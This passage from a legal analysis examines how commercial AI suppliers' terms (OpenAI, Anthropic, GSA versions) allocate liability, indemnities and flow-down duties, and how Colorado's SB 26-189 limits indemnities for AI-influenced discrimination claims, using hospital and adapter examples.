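OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, commit the company to covering claims against business customers that its models' output infringes somebody's intellectual property. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make a similar commitment to paying customers and extend it to the data Anthropic used for training. Microsoft, Google and Amazon began making comparable promises in 2023, when authors and artists were suing AI companies and business customers worried that they would be sued next. Microsoft made its promise conditional on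 customers using its content filters.

Suppose a hospital uses a paid model to write a leaflet, and a publisher sues because one paragraph came from its textbook. The supplier would defend the hospital and pay the judgment. If the leaflet instead gave the wrong dose and a patient followed it, the indemnity would not cover the hospital.

A customer cannot see what went into the training data, so it cannot avoid a copyright claim, but it does decide whether to let a model give medical advice. This only partly justifies treating the two claims differently, because the customer also cannot see a fault in the weights that makes a model misjudge very sick patients, and suppliers do not offer to cover that.

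A customer can still sue the supplier for breach of contract, but the supplier's liability is limited. Anthropic limits its liability for any claim, including negligence and product liability, to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and excludes lost profits. OpenAI's standard services agreement of May 2025 set the same 12-month limit, with an exception for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary of the January 2026 version, describes the same limit. Neither company applies the limit to its promise about infringing output.

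Suppose the adapter had built its triage tool on a hosted model, paid $300,000 in fees over the year and then had to pay the patient $10 million. It could recover at most $300,000 from the supplier, or 3% of its loss, and only by showing that the supplier had broken the contract. This would be hard, because both companies disclaim any promise that the output is accurate.

### Edits, combinations and disabled safeguards

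The promise to cover copyright claims has exceptions, and several of them concern customers who change something.

| What the customer did | OpenAI's cover for output | Anthropic's cover |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the output | None | None to the extent that the claim arises from the edit |
| Used the output with another company's product | None | None to the extent that the claim arises from the combination |
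| Disabled or ignored safety features | None | No specific exception, but none to the extent that the claim arises from a breach of contract |
| Supplied prompts or fine-tuning data it had no right to use | None | None to the extent that the claim arises from the customer's data |
| Should have known that the output infringed | None | None to the extent that the claim arises from that use |

Anthropic's exception applies only "to the extent" that editing caused the claim, so if a nurse shortens the leaflet and the copied paragraph survives, Anthropic would still have to cover the claim. OpenAI's exception applies wherever somebody modified the output or used it with other products. Read literally, it would remove cover from almost everything a business publishes, since people routinely edit text and paste it into other programs. A court might therefore read the exception more narrowly, but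 a customer can't count on that.

Fine-tuning raises a similar problem. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which seem to be an older version of its agreement, excluded infringement claims arising from "fine-tuning, customization, or modification" by anyone other than OpenAI. The May 2025 agreement mentions only modification. A customer that uses OpenAI's own fine-tuning service could argue that OpenAI did the modifying, on its own machines. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the data a customer supplies for fine-tuning is the customer's content, so the customer remains responsible for claims arising from that data.

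Neither company covers everybody. OpenAI excludes beta products and a feature that creates synthetic voices, and free users of AI tools generally get no cover from any supplier, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. People who download weights get no cover either, because none of the open-weight licences compared earlier protects the holder from claims. OpenAI will therefore defend a company over text from its paid service but not over the same text from gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it gives away.

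### What the customer covers

Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customers must cover claims against it that relate to the customer's content, to use of the service in breach of the agreement, or to "Customer Applications". The last category includes any product a customer builds on the service, even one that follows all the rules.

If the adapter had built its tool on OpenAI's service and the patient sued OpenAI, the adapter would have to pay for OpenAI's lawyers and any judgment. The adapter could object that OpenAI was at fault, since California courts usually require clear wording before making one company pay for another's active negligence, and the clause doesn't mention negligence. But the adapter would be arguing this while also defending itself against the patient.

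Anthropic asks for less, requiring its customers to cover claims related to their inputs or to uses that break its policies, but not claims about every product they build. It also can't rely on the promise to the extent that a claim arises from its own violation of the law. Claims "related to" inputs could still include a great deal, since a patient's complaint about a low ranking is arguably related to the medical records the hospital entered.

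Under Apache 2.0, an adapter gets no indemnity but doesn't normally give one either. When the most likely claims are about injuries rather than copyright, the free model may leave the adapter with the better contract. A licence like Meta's leaves the adapter worst off, because the adapter must indemnify the developer and gets no indemnity in return.

### What the customer must pass on to its users

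Commercial suppliers also use flow-down terms. If the adapter sold a tool built on a hosted model, several of its promises would have to reappear in some form in its contract with the hospital:

- Anthropic requires users to follow its usage policy, and requires the customer to tell them not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently.
- OpenAI makes the customer responsible for everything that people do through the customer's application. The customer must not allow them to break the law, breach OpenAI's policies or bypass its safeguards.
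- In its synthetic voice terms, OpenAI makes customers disclose that the speech is AI-generated, forbids them to remove its markers of AI origin, and makes them impose the same rules on their users.

The adapter would be liable to its supplier for the hospital's conduct even if the hospital had agreed to nothing, so it needs matching promises from the hospital. Without them, it would pay for breaches it had no power to prevent. The supplier can enforce these terms by suspending the account.

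### When somebody else runs the model

Suppliers give up some of that power when another company hosts the model. In an earlier version of its service-specific terms, Anthropic named Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI as platforms that sell access to Claude, and required customers to agree that Anthropic was not responsible for them. Under the March 2024 terms for Vertex customers, Anthropic received data such as how much each customer used the model, but not their prompts or the model's answers (Anthropic, 2024).

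This makes an indemnity harder to use. A customer has to show that the disputed text came from the model, through a use the contract allowed. A supplier that ran the model itself might be able to check its own records. If the supplier never received the text, the customer needs its own logs, and without them it could lose its cover because it can't prove where the text came from.

OpenAI has terms for software that customers install on their own machines to use its services. The customer may not modify this software or give it to anyone else, and must permanently delete every copy when the contract ends. OpenAI can end the customer's permission to use the software by written notice. It makes no extra promises about these copies, which have the same disclaimers and liability limits as the hosted service. As with open-weight licences, the supplier may be unable to check that the copies were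 deleted, but here it knows who the customer is and can cut off the online service the software connects to.

### Selling to the federal government

The biggest customers can change these terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for US federal agencies, approved its own version of OpenAI's agreement on 30 April 2026. OpenAI still covers infringement claims, but several other clauses are different:

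- The agency gives no indemnity. Federal law generally bars agencies from making open-ended promises to pay, so a clause like the one on customer applications could not bind them.
- The 12-month limit does not apply to injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence.
- OpenAI can suspend the service if the law requires it or in a security emergency, but it has lost the right to do so merely because the agency broke its policies.

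A Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital that bought on these terms could recover far more from OpenAI after a patient's injury than a private hospital on the standard terms. OpenAI would also have less power to stop the VA hospital from misusing the model. The government has obtained by negotiation some of what the Pentagon wanted in its dispute with Anthropic.

The GSA also published a draft AI clause in 2026 that would make a contractor responsible for the companies that supply the AI in its product, even though those companies have not signed the government contract. A contractor using a hosted model could ask its supplier for matching promises. A contractor that had adapted downloaded open weights would be making promises to the government about the developer's conduct without any contractual right to demand the same from the developer.

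### Whether the promise can be paid

If the adapter is too small to pay a $10 million award, its promise to the hospital depends on its insurance, which may not cover the claim. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add optional exclusions to general liability policies for injury and damage arising from generative AI, using wording from Verisk, which drafts standard forms for the industry. Even if a policy has such an exclusion, the insurer and its customer could disagree about whether a ranking tool built on a language model is "generative". A hospital that relies on its supplier's indemnity should ask to see the supplier's insurance policy as well as the contract.

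The same problem affects the customer's promise to indemnify the supplier. OpenAI may have an indemnity from every small company that builds on its service, but after a serious injury most of those companies could pay only a fraction of what they promised.

### Colorado's rule for discrimination claims

Colorado's governor signed *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) on 14 May 2026, and its main duties begin on 1 January 2027. It replaces the state's 2024 AI law, according to the official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). The new law covers software that processes personal data and produces output, such as a score or ranking, that materially influences a decision about a person's job, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care or public benefits.

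A *deployer* is an organisation that uses such a tool. A *developer* is a business that makes or sells one, makes a component meant for one, or turns other software into one. In the example, the adapter is the developer of the hiring tool, and the company that trained the model may not be a developer.

 

When somebody sues under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws over a decision that such a tool influenced, the court applies four rules from section 1707 of the act:

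1. The adapter and the hospital each answer for their relative fault. The act creates no joint liability beyond what existing law allows.
2. The adapter is liable only if the hospital used the tool in a way that the adapter intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for.
3. A contract term is void if it would indemnify either company against damages for its own part in the discrimination.
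4. That ban does not protect a hospital that used the tool in a way the adapter never intended or sold it for. The adapter can still enforce an indemnity in that case, provided it gave the hospital the documentation that the act requires.

Nguyen and colleagues treat blame as something the companies behind an AI system can divide by contract. Colorado now limits how they can do so for these claims.

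The applicant still needs a claim under existing law, because the act doesn't create a new right to sue. Such a claim is straightforward against an employer. Colorado law also prohibits anyone from aiding or abetting job discrimination, but the adapter could argue that selling a faulty tool doesn't amount to helping an employer discriminate. The applicant would point out that under section 1707 a developer "may be held liable" in such a case, which would mean little if no existing claim could be brought against a developer.

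### The rejected applicant's $100,000

Suppose the adapter sold the tool for hiring as well as triage. The tool marked down people with career breaks, which put women at a disadvantage. The hospital's recruiters copied its ranking without reading the CVs. A court awards an applicant $100,000 and finds the adapter 70% at fault and the hospital 30%.

| Situation | Adapter bears | Hospital bears | Applicant receives |
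|---|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | $70,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Hospital promised to cover the adapter, and the promise is valid | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Adapter promised to cover the hospital, and the promise is valid | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Either promise, under Colorado's rule | $70,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Colorado's rule, adapter bankrupt, no joint liability | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

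The ban protects a hospital whose supplier insisted on a one-sided contract, and it preserves the adapter's incentive to test for bias. But it also stops a small hospital from accepting an adapter's offer to cover everything, which might have been sensible if the adapter understood the tool much better than the hospital did. The act allows both companies to buy insurance, which weakens the incentive to be careful much as an indemnity does, though insurers can at least charge careless companies more.

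The last row is the weak point for the applicant, who could have collected the full $100,000 from the hospital under joint liability.

The ban may also void indemnities for claims unrelated to discrimination, because it applies to the whole "provision". If a single clause requires the hospital to cover the adapter for every kind of claim, the entire clause could fail, although the act preserves other contract terms and a court might remove only the offending part. Companies can avoid this argument by putting discrimination in a separate clause. Arbitration outside Colorado poses a different risk. Anthropic's American customers agree to California law and arbitration in San Francisco, and an arbitrator there would have to decide whether to apply Colorado's ban.

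### Is the hospital exempt?

Sections 1701 to 1706 of the act, which contain its definitions and its duties on documentation, notices and appeals, don't apply to health-care organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The exemption doesn't cover employment decisions, so a hospital has all of a deployer's duties when it ranks job applicants.

The hospital must tell applicants that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it must explain the tool's role and how to find out more, including the tool's name, version and developer. The applicant can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the hospital 60 days to fix a violation. But applicants can use the information to identify whom to sue, which people harmed by an AI system often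 struggle to do.

For triage, the hospital only has to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technology. Section 1707 is not on the list of exempted sections, so its rules on fault and indemnities apparently still apply if a patient claims that the tool ranked them low because of race. That reading is awkward because the section depends on definitions that don't apply under the exemption. The injured patient in the example has an ordinary injury claim, which the act doesn't affect, and the adapter can lawfully promise to cover the hospital for it.

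The adapter's position on triage is less certain. The exemption includes a hospital's "business associates", which under HIPAA are broadly companies that handle patient data for it. An adapter whose tool runs on the hospital's own servers may never see that data, so it may not qualify. A separate exemption covers medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees, and it has no exception for employment. An adapter could argue that a device used for triage stays exempt when recruiters use it on CVs, but lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended that.

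Unlike the state frontier laws, Colorado's act requires the adapter to give each organisation using its hiring tool direct notice, within a reasonable time, of material updates and changes to the tool's known limitations. An adapter that discovers the bias after the sale arguably has to tell the hospital. The act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, regardless of when the hospital installed the tool, so a copy from 2026 gets no lasting exemption like the one the EU gives older systems.

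### Why the wording of intended use matters

An adapter's brochure can determine whether it owes $70,000 or nothing. If it sold the tool only for triage, and the hospital decided by itself to try it on CVs, the adapter is not liable under section 1707. But any one of the six ways of approving a use counts as approval, so a contract that allows only triage will not protect an adapter whose salesperson demonstrated the tool on CVs, or whose software included a template for ranking candidates.

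OpenAI's terms show how hard it can be to say what a product is for. OpenAI states that its services "are not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". In the same document, it tells users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to apply their own professional judgement in decisions about patients and not to rely mainly on the output, so it clearly expects clinicians to use the product in some decisions about care. A court applying Colorado's test would probably consider that expectation and the marketing as well as the disclaimer.

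If the hospital's use was unauthorised, it should owe the applicant the whole $100,000, but the act does not settle this. If a jury still thought the tool's design was 70% to blame, the hospital could argue that it owes only $30,000 and that nobody owes the rest. The better reading is that a jury cannot assign any of the fault to a company the act protects, because otherwise a hospital would save money by misusing a tool.

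### Models with no stated use

If the original developer published its weights under Apache 2.0 and described them as a general-purpose model, without mentioning hiring, it is probably not a "developer" under Colorado's act. A company that makes a component counts only if it designed, marketed or otherwise meant the component for tools that influence these decisions. The act also excludes a company whose component ends up in such a tool without its actual knowledge. Even if a court treated the company as a developer, the company could argue that it never intended this use.

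The applicant could reply that a licence allowing every use allows hiring, so the developer "contracted for" it. This argument has the same weakness here as under the EU's product liability rules. A model description that recommends the weights for ranking people would be much better evidence that the developer contracted for that use.

Developers are therefore safest in Colorado if they say very little about what a model is for, although adapters need that information. However, California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish their models' intended uses, and a use listed there could count as "documented" in Colorado. A cautious developer will probably describe its model in general terms and advise against using it for decisions about people.

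The developer should also be careful about how it corrects its model. If it learns that the model is biased in hiring tools and publishes new weights to correct this, it has made a component with hiring in mind, and it knows where some copies will go. If an adapter installs those weights, the applicant has a better argument that the act now covers the developer. A general correction that doesn't mention hiring would carry less risk but would also tell adapters less about what was wrong.

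If experts show that the bias was already in the published weights, the act divides the fault between the adapter and the hospital, because the company that released the weights is neither a developer nor a deployer under the act. The adapter would probably bear most of the loss because it chose the model and sold it for hiring, and Apache 2.0 gives it no indemnity. It might ask the court to assign part of the fault to the company that released the weights, even though that company isn't a party to the case, as Colorado's general rules on fault allow in injury cases. If the court agreed, the applicant would lose that part of the $100,000 unless they found another way to sue the company.
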